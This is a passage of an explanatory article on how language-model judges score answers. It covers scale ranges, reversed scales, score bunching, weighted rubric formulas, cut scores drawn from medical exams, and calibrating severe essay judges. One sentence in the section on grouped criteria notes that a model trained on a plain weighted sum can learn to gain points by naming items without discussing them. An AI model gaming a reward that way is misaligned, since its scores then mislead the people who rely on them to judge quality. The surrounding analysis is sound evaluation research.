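According to the researchers, the judge reuses familiar numbers without fully adapting them to the given limits. An odd maximum does little harm if a familiar number lies close to it. With a range from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge often gave 2.0, which converts to about 95 out of 100, and only 12.1% of scores moved by more than 10 points. With a range from 3.7 to 4.7, the most common score was 4.6, and 59.2% of scores moved that much. The 59.2% figure is fragile, however, because 4.6 converts to exactly 90, right on the 10-point threshold.

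A change to the prompt supports this account, at least in part. With an added instruction to use the maximum for a "fully correct, perfect answer", the share of scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0 to 5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of math problems. The judge could use 7.2 once its meaning was clear. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Most chat answers could be improved, so the word "perfect" may have raised the standard there as well as clarifying the number. Kim and colleagues say they don't know the underlying mechanism.

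An experiment with nothing to grade gives more direct evidence of favorite numbers. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five open models for a random whole number within the scoring range. The models chose some numbers more often than others, and the pattern varied with the model, the range and any grading instructions placed before the request.

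The researchers then used the pattern to correct real scores. For each number $y$ they computed

$$B(y) = \log U(y) - \log P_{\text{random}}(y)$$

where $U(y)$ is the probability under an even distribution and $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ is the model's own. They added $\lambda B(y)$ to the logit of $y$, choosing the strength $\lambda$ on a sample with human scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, for example, an even distribution gives each number a probability of 1/6. If a model picks 4 half the time, $B(4)$ is log(1/3). With $\lambda = 1$, the correction cuts the weight of 4 to a third before the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1 again.

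With the grading instructions included, the correction raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for the similarity of two sentences. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama 3.1 8B, which improved from 0.07 to 0.47, while two of the other four judges barely changed. Favorite numbers are therefore a source of error in some judges, but correcting for them left the judges weak at rating the helpfulness of chatbot answers, where the average correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.14.

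### Choosing between 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100

Consistency between ranges doesn't show which range to use, so Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared language models' scores with people's. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks, on three scales that all allowed fractions. The researchers averaged the students' scores and the models' scores separately, then measured how well the two averages matched, using a version of the intraclass correlation that requires the scores themselves to agree.

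| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

The 0 to 5 scale did best overall, but only slightly better than 0 to 100, and the ranking varied by task. On MT-Bench, agreement was highest with 0 to 10 (0.570, against 0.517 for 0 to 5). On sentence similarity, 0 to 100 did best. Each of these comparisons uses only 25 items.

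The people's scores also changed with the scale, so the weak result for 0 to 10 isn't due only to the language models. Among the six men on the panel, reliability fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, and agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. The women's reliability stayed almost the same, and their agreement with the models fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The ratings of a few men may explain much of the dip, and another panel could produce a different ranking of the scales.

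Li and colleagues also compared each model's own scores across the three scales, after converting them to a common range. The scores matched closely for toxicity and moral choices, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.96. For the open-ended answers in MT-Bench, the average was 0.74. Part of that disagreement between scales is random, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.

A scale that agrees well with people may still be too coarse to separate two good answers. Girrbach and colleagues tested scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 on pairs for which GPT-4 had already chosen the better answer. On the shorter scale, Llama 3 70B scored the chosen answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied in 42.5% and scored it lower in 7.4%. On the longer scale, the figures were 61.2%, 27.1% and 11.7%. The longer scale broke many ties, and it broke them in favor of GPT-4's choice more than twice as often as against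 it. A developer who wants scores close to human ones has some reason to choose 0 to 5. One who needs to pick the better of two answers would do better with 1 to 10, or with the probability-weighted mean if the judge's probabilities are usable.

### Reversing the scale

In most rubrics a higher number means a better answer. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tests what happens when the numbers run the other way. Kim and colleagues took rubrics in which 5 meant "excellent" and changed them so that 1 meant "excellent", leaving the criteria as they were. A judge that follows the descriptions should switch from 5 to 1 for an excellent answer. To compare the two versions, the researchers converted each reversed score $s^r$ back to the usual direction:

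$$\tilde{s}^{\,r} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s^{r}$$

On a 1 to 5 scale, this is 6 minus the score.

They also ran the normal rubric twice, because a judge that can't repeat its own score will appear to react to any change. They measured bias as the agreement between the two normal runs minus the agreement between a normal run and the reversed one. For summaries, Google's Gemma 4 31B repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time but matched them only 80.8% of the time after the reversal, a deficit of 16.9 points. GPT-5.4 had similar agreement after the reversal, 81.9%, but its two normal runs agreed only 86.2% of the time, so its deficit was about 4 points.

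The researchers tested seven judges on five benchmarks. The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations, and in 30 it was above 2 points, their threshold for a meaningful effect. It was largest for Gemma on the 1 to 10 scale of MT-Bench, at 33.3 points.

GPT-4o-mini applied a different standard when the scale was reversed. On a subset of the summaries, two normal runs agreed 90% of the time and two reversed runs 87%, but a normal and a reversed run agreed only 65% of the time. Careless errors with an unusual scale can't fully explain this gap, because they would also have made the two reversed runs disagree with each other. The test doesn't show which direction gives more accurate scores.

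Six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on factual consistency, which they could check against the summary's source, and their largest on coherence or relevance. The study of thirteen ranges found a similar split between checkable and judgment-heavy tasks. Kim and colleagues treat checkability as only a possible explanation, partly because safety, which has fairly explicit criteria, was also among the most affected qualities on another benchmark.

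A partial remedy is to average the score from the normal scale with the score from the reversed scale, after converting the latter back to the normal direction. This improved agreement with human ratings of individual answers in 13 of 14 cases, usually by a small amount. For GPT-4o-mini on one benchmark, the rank correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.36. The method requires twice as many runs, and averaging any two runs reduces random error, so the gain doesn't come only from removing the effect of the scale's direction.

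### Scores that bunch together

Judges often leave much of a scale unused, and which part they use depends on the task. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found central tendency, a pull toward the middle of the scale, in the scoring of a test for cognitive impairment. Patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The prompt described all six levels, and the researchers chose about 100 drawings for each.

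GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have received a 0. Of the 100 drawings that deserved a 5, it gave a 4 to 60 and a 5 to only 22. It also gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, so in this balanced sample, a drawing that got a 5 from GPT-5 was more likely to deserve a 4 than a 5.

Some error toward the center of the scale is unavoidable, since a rater who misjudges a drawing at the bottom can only score it too high. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on thousands of scored drawings. GPT-5 erred toward the center in 34.0% of its scores and the trained model in 25.6%, so the limits of the scale explain much of GPT-5's error toward the center but not all of it.

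Adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each level, raised GPT-5's accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but on the worst only from 35% to 41%. The researchers also removed the medical terms from the prompt, in case these had made the model cautious, but accuracy on the best drawings dropped to 5%. They suggest that the models may have learned people's reluctance to give extreme ratings through training on human preferences, but their experiments didn't test this.

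Scores for chat answers cluster near the top of the scale instead. In the tests by Girrbach and colleagues, answers that GPT-4 had preferred usually scored above 8 out of 10, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, a model trained specifically for judging, still gave the rejected answers an average of between 7 and 8. According to the researchers, this is because most answers look good when the judge sees them alone, without a reference answer for comparison. GPT-5-mini's 78.9% share of top scores fits this pattern and shows that language models don't always avoid the ends of a scale.

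### What a 7 means

In that test, 7 was an ordinary score from Qwen2.5 70B for an answer missing its comparison, so it would be a mistake to read 7 out of 10 as "good". A score's meaning depends on the other scores the same judge gives with the same prompt and range, and another judge may be consistently harsher or more lenient. For example, *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) reports that AI raters in medicine often give higher scores than people do.

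A 7 is also not a percentage, since it lies 70% of the way up a scale from 0 to 10 but only two-thirds of the way up one from 1 to 10. On either scale, a 7 doesn't mean that the answer meets seven of ten criteria. The steps between scores may also be unequal, although statistical tools such as graded response models can estimate how a judge spaces its scores.

Scores can still support comparisons when everything else stays fixed. In their study of thirteen ranges, Kim and colleagues also compared eight answering models on six of them. Average scores on Arena-Hard were as much as 9.8 points lower on other ranges than on the 0 to 5 scale, but the order of the eight models never changed. Averaging over hundreds of answers removes much of the random variation in single scores, but not every effect of the scale. Reversing the scale's direction changed the top-ranked model for two of seven judges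 on one benchmark.

A judge that gives an answer a 7 may give the same answer an 8 on the next run. A developer can make a 7 more informative by describing in the prompt what each level requires, running the judge several times and comparing the results with human scores. For the medicine reply, the description of a 7 would have to state whether an answer with a dangerous dose can receive that score.

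## How separate verdicts are added up into a score

When a judge marks criteria one at a time, the rubric's designers, not the judge, decide how much a dangerous dose counts against the rest of the reply. They decide this in advance, when they choose the formula that turns the verdicts into a score.

### The weighted sum

The usual formula is a normalized weighted sum:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

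Here $m$ is the number of criteria. The verdict $v_i$ is 1 if the answer has the property that criterion $i$ describes, and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_i$ is positive for a property the answer should have and negative for a fault it should avoid. The denominator contains only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults gets 1. If all the weights are positive and equal, $S$ is the share of criteria that the answer passes.

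*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in law and finance, uses whole-number weights from −10 to 10, excluding zero. The expert who writes a rubric first picks a level of importance for each criterion and then a number within that level. "Critically important" criteria get 8 to 10 points, "important" ones 4 to 7 and "slightly important" ones 1 to 3. Three levels of harm use the same ranges with negative numbers. One negative criterion, for example, describes an answer that discusses a section of the tax code irrelevant to the question.

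Penalties can push a score below zero, and benchmarks handle this differently. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents summarize clinical evidence, raises every negative score to zero. PRBench averages a model's scores first, then raises the average to zero if it is negative. A model that scores −0.4 on one task and 0.8 on another therefore averages 0.4 under the first method and 0.2 under the second.

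### One set of verdicts, three results

The medicine reply passes nine criteria and fails the one on the maximum daily dose. Three common scoring rules give very different results for these ten verdicts.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9 / 10 | 0.90 |
| Weight of 10 for the dose, 1 for each other criterion | 9 / (9 + 10) | 0.47 |
| Every criterion required | One failure is enough | Fail |

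All three rows have the same verdicts, so the gap between 90% and the holistic score of 3 out of 10 comes from the rule used to combine the verdicts and doesn't require any disagreement about what the reply contains.

A weighted sum is a compensatory rule, meaning that strength on some criteria can make up for failure on others. Requiring every criterion to be met is a conjunctive rule, which allows no compensation. Giving the dose criterion more weight makes compensation harder but doesn't rule it out. The criterion would need a weight of 21, more than twice the PRBench maximum, to bring the score down to 0.30.

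*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) includes a simple check for this problem. The designer calculates the score of an answer that completely fails one essential requirement but satisfies everything else. For the dose, that score is 0.90 with equal weights and 0.47 with the heavier weight.

PRBench defines critically important criteria as those an answer must meet to address the question adequately, so missing any one of them should make the answer inadequate. But its scoring formula lets points from other criteria make up for a miss, so an answer can fail a critically important criterion and still earn most of the points.

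### Requiring some criteria and adding up the rest

A conjunctive rule over a whole rubric is strict, and it also lets a single wrong verdict fail a good answer. Suppose a judge gets each verdict right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. A flawless answer would then pass every criterion in a ten-criterion rubric only about 60% of the time, because $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Designers can limit this by making only some criteria compulsory.

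*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds a gate to the weighted sum. The score becomes zero if the answer fails any criterion labeled essential, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise the score is the weighted sum. If the dose is labeled essential, the medicine reply gets zero whatever the weights are. A reply that omits only the alcohol warning still gets 0.90 under equal weights, unless that warning is also labeled essential.

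*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead divides the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer satisfies all of it:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

$I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the sum of their weights, ignoring minus signs. The value $q_i$ is 1 if the reply meets a positive criterion or avoids a listed fault, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the maximum dose shares a group with the usual single dose and the interval between doses. With equal weights, a reply that gets the maximum wrong loses all three points, and its score falls to 0.70. Meeting the other criteria in a group can't make up for failing one, but meeting criteria in other groups still can.

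The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases to test how far a plain weighted sum lets points on some items make up for failures on others. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. That is no more than the change of about a point from paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning. A model trained on such a score can learn to gain points by naming items without discussing them.

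Grouping the same criteria removed the reward for naming an item (−0.3 points), but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points. One possible reason is that many answers had already failed the group containing that advice, so they had no credit from that group to lose.

### Two faults of equal weights

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which equal weights can put the worse answer ahead. First, several minor criteria can outweigh an essential one. In the paper's example, an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France scores lower than one that names the wrong city but includes a heading and a friendly closing.

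The other fault is that overlapping criteria count the same property more than once. In a second example, an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours scores lower than a less informative one, whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. The same could happen in a medical rubric with separate criteria for "advises seeing a doctor if the pain persists" and "explains when to get medical help", since a single sentence could satisfy both.

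PRBench tells its experts not to repeat criteria, so that a model doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, limits the effect of repetition by giving each category of criteria a fixed share of the score, so splitting a category into more checks doesn't increase its share. The weights of single criteria range from 0.08% for the file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation.

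*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), by contrast, keeps overlapping criteria. It has language models write criteria from the standpoint of several roles and deletes only exact duplicates. If criteria written for different roles independently cover the same property, the repetition may be a sign that the property is important, and merging them would reduce its influence on the score. This argument is stronger for criteria with independent origins than for one writer's paraphrases of the same requirement.

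### Penalties for errors

Positive criteria alone can't distinguish an omission from an error. A reply that gives no maximum dose and a reply that gives a dangerous one both fail "states the maximum daily dose". If that criterion has a weight of 10 and both replies meet the other nine criteria, worth 1 each, both score 9/19, or 0.47. Adding a negative criterion, "gives a maximum dose above the safe limit", with a weight of −10 separates them. The reply that gives no dose stays at 0.47, while the dangerous one drops to (9 − 10)/19, or −0.05.

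Wording a criterion positively or negatively also changes the score. Suppose the rubric contains the nine minor criteria and only the negative version of the dose criterion. The denominator is 9 instead of 19, and the medicine reply gets (9 − 10)/9, or −0.11, compared with 0.47 for the same error when the rubric had only the positive version.

Akyürek and colleagues offer a correction that measures the score from the lowest possible value instead of from zero. If $P$ is the sum of the positive weights and $N$ is the sum of the negative weights without their minus signs, then

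$$\tilde{S} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i + N}{P + N}$$

For the medicine reply, this gives (−1 + 10)/(9 + 10), which is 0.47 again. But the correction also gives answers credit for avoiding faults they had no chance to commit. An empty reply would get 10/19, or 0.53, which is higher than the medicine reply's score. Akyürek and colleagues use this version to compare categories of criteria and keep the ordinary formula for the overall ranking.

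### Do importance weights improve the ranking?

The examples show that weights can matter, but not how often they do. Yang and colleagues tested this with weights that GPT-4.1 derived by comparing criteria two at a time. For each pair, the model received the user's request and the rubric and chose the more important criterion, then chose again with the pair in reverse order. If it chose the same criterion both times, that criterion was meant to weigh $\alpha$ times as much as the other. Otherwise the two counted as equal.

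The researchers put these ratios into a matrix $A$ and solved

$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$ and $w$ is the list of weights. The solution reproduces every ratio if the ratios are consistent and is a compromise if they aren't. When the comparisons contradicted one another too much, for example by ranking dose above interval, interval above tone and tone above dose, the model repeated them with its earlier choices and reasons in view.

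The table shows how often the better of two answers got the higher score, with half credit for a tie. All the methods used the same verdicts and differed only in their weights. For the "direct" weights, GPT-4.1 assigned numbers to all the criteria at once.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Direct weights | Weights from paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
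| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Paired comparisons improved accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points over equal weights. The researchers chose $\alpha$ and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each benchmark, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on a new one. The method also needs many requests to the model, at least 90 for a rubric with ten criteria.

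Accuracy hardly changed once $\alpha$ was 2 or more, but the scores can change a great deal. If the dose is judged more important than each of the other nine criteria and those nine are tied, the medicine reply gets 0.82 with $\alpha = 2$ and 0.47 with $\alpha = 10$. The comparisons only establish which criterion is more important, so the researchers have to decide how much more important it is when they choose $\alpha$. Testing only which of two answers is better gives them little guidance on that choice.

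*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares a simple weighted sum with three more elaborate schemes, using the same criteria and verdicts for each. One scheme added up scores within a hierarchy of topics, one reduced the weight of criteria whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together, and one did both. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the simple sum was right on 73.2% of pairs and the alternatives on 72.2% to 72.6%. With Llama 3.1 405B, the simple sum was right on 73.0% and the alternatives on 71.3% to 73.3%.

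However, the simple sum in this experiment already used importance weights from 1 to 5, which a language model had assigned. Qian and colleagues never tested equal weights, so their result doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, who found gains over equal weights. The two studies differ more on whether refined weights are better than rough ones, but even there the gap is modest. In Yang and colleagues' tests, paired comparisons beat the correction for correlated criteria by only 0.2 to 1.8 points.

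A third study found almost no benefit from weights. Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Utility*, used rubrics to assess sets of documents for Yuanbao Search, an AI search engine from the Chinese company Tencent. On 2,000 pairs of document sets, the full rubric matched people's choices 79.3% of the time. The match rate was 79.0% with equal weights and 72.8% without negative criteria.

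The 0.3-point drop from using equal weights is a net change of about six pairs, which could easily be chance. The 6.5-point drop from removing the negative criteria is about 130 pairs, which is much harder to dismiss as chance. But the two changes aren't equivalent, because equal weights keep all the verdicts, whereas removing the negative criteria discards information about faults. The result is good evidence for including penalties but little evidence of how heavy they should be.

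### How often an essential criterion is at stake

Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two answers only if each passes a criterion that the other fails. A reply that meets all ten criteria beats the medicine reply under any positive weights. A reply that gives the correct maximum dose but omits two of the minor points loses to the medicine reply by 0.80 to 0.90 with equal weights, but wins by 0.89 to 0.47 when the dose has a weight of 10.

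If such conflicts occur in only 5% of a benchmark's pairs, even perfect weights can't raise accuracy by more than 5 points, except by breaking ties. Two answers that pass the same number of criteria always tie under equal weights, but unequal weights can separate them. Some of the gain from paired comparisons may come from breaking ties, as it did when researchers replaced a judge's most likely score with the probability-weighted mean.

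None of the three studies reports how often the two answers differed on an essential criterion, so we can't tell whether this explains their different results. The largest gain in the table is on precise instructions, where a single violation may well decide which answer is better. That would fit the explanation, but the pattern depends on the judge. When Yang and colleagues used GLM-5.1 to give the verdicts, the gain was 3.5 points on precise instructions and 4.6 on hard chat, which had previously shown the smallest gain. In the search study, the graders compared sets of several documents, and a missing fact may rarely make a whole set useless. A better test would report accuracy separately for pairs that differ on an essential criterion.

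### Weighting verdicts by certainty

A weight can also reflect how sure the judge is of a verdict. In an example from *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an anxious user asks for help with a job interview. One reply is warm and practical, and the other is correct but curt. The judge wrongly credits the curt reply with an empathetic tone, so the curt reply wins by four criteria to three.

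The researchers prompt the judge six times about each criterion, with different wording each time, and take the majority verdict. To find out what disagreement among the six answers means, they collected about 2,000 verdicts with known correct labels (1 for pass, 0 for fail). For each verdict, they calculated the distance $s_i$ between the share of "pass" answers and the correct label. If five of the six answers are "pass", the distance is 1/6 when the correct label is 1 and 5/6 when it is 0.

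For a new verdict, $s$ is the distance between the share of "pass" answers and the majority verdict. With $n$ labeled verdicts, the raw weight is

$$w = \frac{1 + \text{number of labeled verdicts with } s_i \ge s}{n + 1}$$

A unanimous verdict has a distance of $s = 0$ and always gets a weight of 1. If the judge splits five to one, and 299 of 1,999 labeled verdicts have a distance of at least 1/6, the weight is (299 + 1)/(1,999 + 1), or 0.15. The method guarantees that if new verdicts resemble the labeled ones statistically, the chance that a verdict is correct and still gets a weight of 0.15 or less is at most 15%.

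Across three judges and five benchmarks, the method beat equal weights in all 15 comparisons, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. Part of the gain comes from the majority vote. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points with voting and equal weights, 3.5 points with certainty weights and no voting, and 6.6 points with voting and certainty weights together.

Voting helps in the interview example because it can correct the verdict on tone. Removing that verdict would only tie the two replies, at three of four criteria each. For the warm reply to win without the correction, the weights of other verdicts would have to change too.

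Neither voting nor weighting makes up for poor criteria. When Pan and colleagues replaced RubricBench's human-checked rubrics with ones written by a language model, DeepSeek's accuracy under equal weights fell from 78.0% to 50.1%, about the level of guessing. Certainty weighting raised it only to 51.5%. This supports Qian and colleagues' view that the choice of criteria matters more than how verdicts are combined.

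Verdicts on the more important criteria are sometimes also more reliable. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared Claude and Gemini as judges of research agents, the two models agreed on 74.2% of verdicts for the least important criteria and about 81% for the others. In such a rubric, weighting criteria by importance also reduces the influence of the less reliable verdicts. But the pattern didn't hold for every agent. For Google's agent, which ranked first, the judges' kappa was especially low on the core criteria, at 0.31.

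When an important verdict is uncertain, certainty weights can make the score less accurate. Suppose the judge is sure of the nine passes in the medicine reply but fails the dose in only four of six answers, and this split gives the dose verdict a weight of 0.1. The dangerous reply then scores 9/9.1, or 0.99, compared with 0.90 under equal weights.

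## How a score is turned into a pass or a fail

A pass share of 90% or a holistic score of 3 out of 10 becomes a pass or a fail only when someone chooses a cut score, the number at or above which an answer passes. With cuts of 70% for the pass share and 6 out of 10 for the holistic score, the medicine reply passes by its pass share and fails by its holistic score, which makes it a discordant case.

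### One ranking, two sets of verdicts

The medicine reply is discordant because the two formats weigh the wrong dose differently. Other answers are discordant only because of where the cuts lie. Suppose a judge grades five more replies in both formats, with the same cuts:

| Reply | Pass share | Verdict at 70% | Holistic score | Verdict at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | Pass | 9 | Pass |
| B | 90% | Pass | 7 | Pass |
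| C | 80% | Pass | 5 | Fail |
| D | 70% | Pass | 4 | Fail |
| E | 50% | Fail | 2 | Fail |

The replies rank in the same order under both formats, but C and D pass on the checklist and fail on the holistic score. Either lowering the holistic cutoff to 4 or raising the checklist cutoff to 90% would remove both conflicts.

When two formats rank all answers identically, the share of answers on which they disagree equals the difference between their pass rates. Here that is 80% − 40% = 40%, and the same format passes both disputed answers. If some answers pass only by the checklist and others only by the holistic score, the formats must rank the answers differently. Moving a cutoff then tends to reduce one kind of disagreement and increase the other.

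### Examiners who record both

Medical schools had to turn scores into passes and fails long before language models wrote assessments. In an objective structured clinical examination, students perform a practical task at each of several stations. An examiner fills in a checklist for each task and often adds an overall rating.

Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Holistic rubric vs. analytic rubric for measuring clinical performance levels*, compared the two on 488 performances by third-year students at a Korean medical school. The checklists had 14 to 18 items, and the holistic rating ran from 0 to 4.

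| | Passed the checklist | Failed the checklist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the holistic rating | 394 | 48 | 442 |
| Failed the holistic rating | 14 | 32 | 46 |

Of the 80 performances that failed the checklist, 48 passed the holistic rating. Of the 408 that passed the checklist, 14 failed the holistic rating. The two scores correlated strongly (0.75), but kappa for the pass/fail verdicts was only 0.44.

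On both the holistic rating and the checklist, the researchers failed any performance that scored more than one standard deviation below the average. The holistic rating had an average of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the cutoff was 1.6. Ratings were whole numbers, so a 2 passed and a 1 failed. The checklist had a much finer scale, with a cutoff of about 9.6 points and an average of 12.5.

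We can roughly separate the effect of the cuts from the effect of the ranking. Different cuts alone could explain 34 of the conflicts, because the holistic rating passed 34 more performances than the checklist did. The other 28, 14 in each direction, could only have happened if the examiners also ranked some performances differently in the two formats. Neither cut shows whether a student was competent, because both depend on how well the other students did.

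Borderline regression is a way of setting the checklist's cut from the examiners' overall ratings. For each station, the school plots every student's checklist mark against the overall rating and fits a straight line. The cut is the checklist mark that the line gives for a "borderline" rating:

$$\text{cut} = a + b \, g_{\text{borderline}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the intercept and slope of the line, and $g_{\text{borderline}}$ is the number that stands for "borderline" on the rating scale. A station with an easy checklist gets a higher cut score than one with a hard checklist.

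Elabd, Abdul-Kadir and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of the Checklist Scoring Systems, Global Rating Systems*, applied the method to 319 students at a Saudi university that had always used a fixed pass mark of 70% on the checklist. Staff had noticed that some students got high checklist marks they didn't deserve, while others performed well and got lower ones, so examiners began to add an overall rating of fail, borderline, pass, good or excellent.

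The failure rate depended heavily on the method. By the overall rating, 7.2% of students were borderline or worse. At the fixed cut of 70%, 11% failed. Borderline regression gave cuts between 72.8% and 77.4% for the 11 stations, and at the average of 74.4%, 54 of the 319 students would have failed. That is 16.9%, though Elabd and colleagues give it as both 16.68% and 17.47%.

More than twice as many students fail under the cut as under the overall ratings it is based on, because the line gives the typical checklist mark of a borderline student and marks scatter widely around it. Only 23 students were rated borderline or below, so at least 31 of the 54 who failed were rated "pass" or better.

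A developer could use the same method to match a judge's pass shares to its holistic scores. Suppose the fitted line is 40% plus 8 percentage points for each point of the holistic score, and a holistic score of 5 counts as borderline. The cut for the pass share is then 80%. The medicine reply has a holistic score of 3, for which the line predicts a pass share of 64%, but its actual pass share is 90%, so it still passes. Regression aligns the two scales on average, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement for an answer far from the line.

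How far answers lie from the line varies with the task. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, studied 93 students at 20 stations and calculated how much of the variation in one score the other could explain. This share ranged from 35% at a physical examination station to 87% at a station on managing a patient's treatment. Where agreement is weak, they suggest letting the checklist decide and using the overall rating only for borderline cases. That rule would also pass the medicine reply, because 90% is far from borderline.

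### Twelve judges and a pass mark of 600

A further difficulty is that different language models can score the same work at very different levels. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured these differences with methods that testing agencies use for human examiners. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese essays, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times. The plan for the main analyses was recorded before data collection began.

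The Portuguese essays were practice for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge rated an essay from 0 to 200 on five criteria, for a total of up to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. The 219-point gap between the two is more than a full 40-point step on each of the five criteria.

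A judge's quality is usually measured by the correlation between its scores and human scores. Like Kendall's tau, this correlation isn't affected by a constant difference between the two sets of scores. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both reached 0.53, although Llama's scores averaged 40 points below the human scores and Claude's averaged 189 points below.

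The Portuguese human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual graders. This makes it uncertain which judges are too severe but doesn't affect the 219 points between them. The English essays offer a better comparison because two trained raters scored each one. On each of the four English essay sets, the raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Comparing eleven judges with two people exaggerates the contrast, since a larger group usually has a wider range. By a measure that allows for group size, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters.

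Severity has its greatest effect at a cut. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays even though their human scores were passes. It wrongly passed only 1%. Sunkavalli then tried to correct the judges with an anchor set, a sample of essays with trusted human scores. The simplest correction adds the average difference between human and judge scores to every score the judge gives:

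$$s' = s + (\bar{h} - \bar{s})$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score for a new essay, and $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the average human and judge scores on the anchor set. A second correction, linear equating, also stretches or compresses the judge's scores to match the spread of the human ones:

$$s' = \bar{h} + \frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_s}(s - \bar{s})$$

where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_s$ are the two standard deviations. A third, equipercentile equating, gives an essay the human score that holds the same rank on the anchor set as the judge's score does. The table shows the results with 100 anchor essays, tested on other essays. The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

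| Correction | Typical error, average of the judges | Wrongly failed by Nova Lite | Wrongly passed by Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 points | 56% | 1% |
| Average difference | 160 points | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 points | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 points | 14% | 14% |

The simplest correction cut wrong verdicts from 57% of all essays to 26%. It also reversed the balance of errors, so that more essays passed wrongly than failed wrongly. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 anchor essays, which brought the typical error down to 167 points. The error was 162 points with 30 anchor essays and 160 with 100. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass/fail decisions alone, even after correction.

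These tests of pass marks and corrections are exploratory because they were not part of the original plan. They also treat one human score per essay as correct, although human graders make errors too. But a similar test gave an even starker result. It used one set of English essays, a pass mark of 4 out of 6, and one trained rater's scores as the standard. The judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of the essays, with a median of 66%, while the other trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

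Adding a constant to a judge's scores can't correct them if the judge scores some essays too high and others too low. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact. Essays with very low human scores include some that the human grader underrated, and any second grader will tend to score those higher.

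To avoid the artifact, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The pattern held in two of the four essay sets, was absent in one and was reversed in the fourth. Where it holds, adding a constant raises weak essays' scores too far, which could explain some of the wrong passes.

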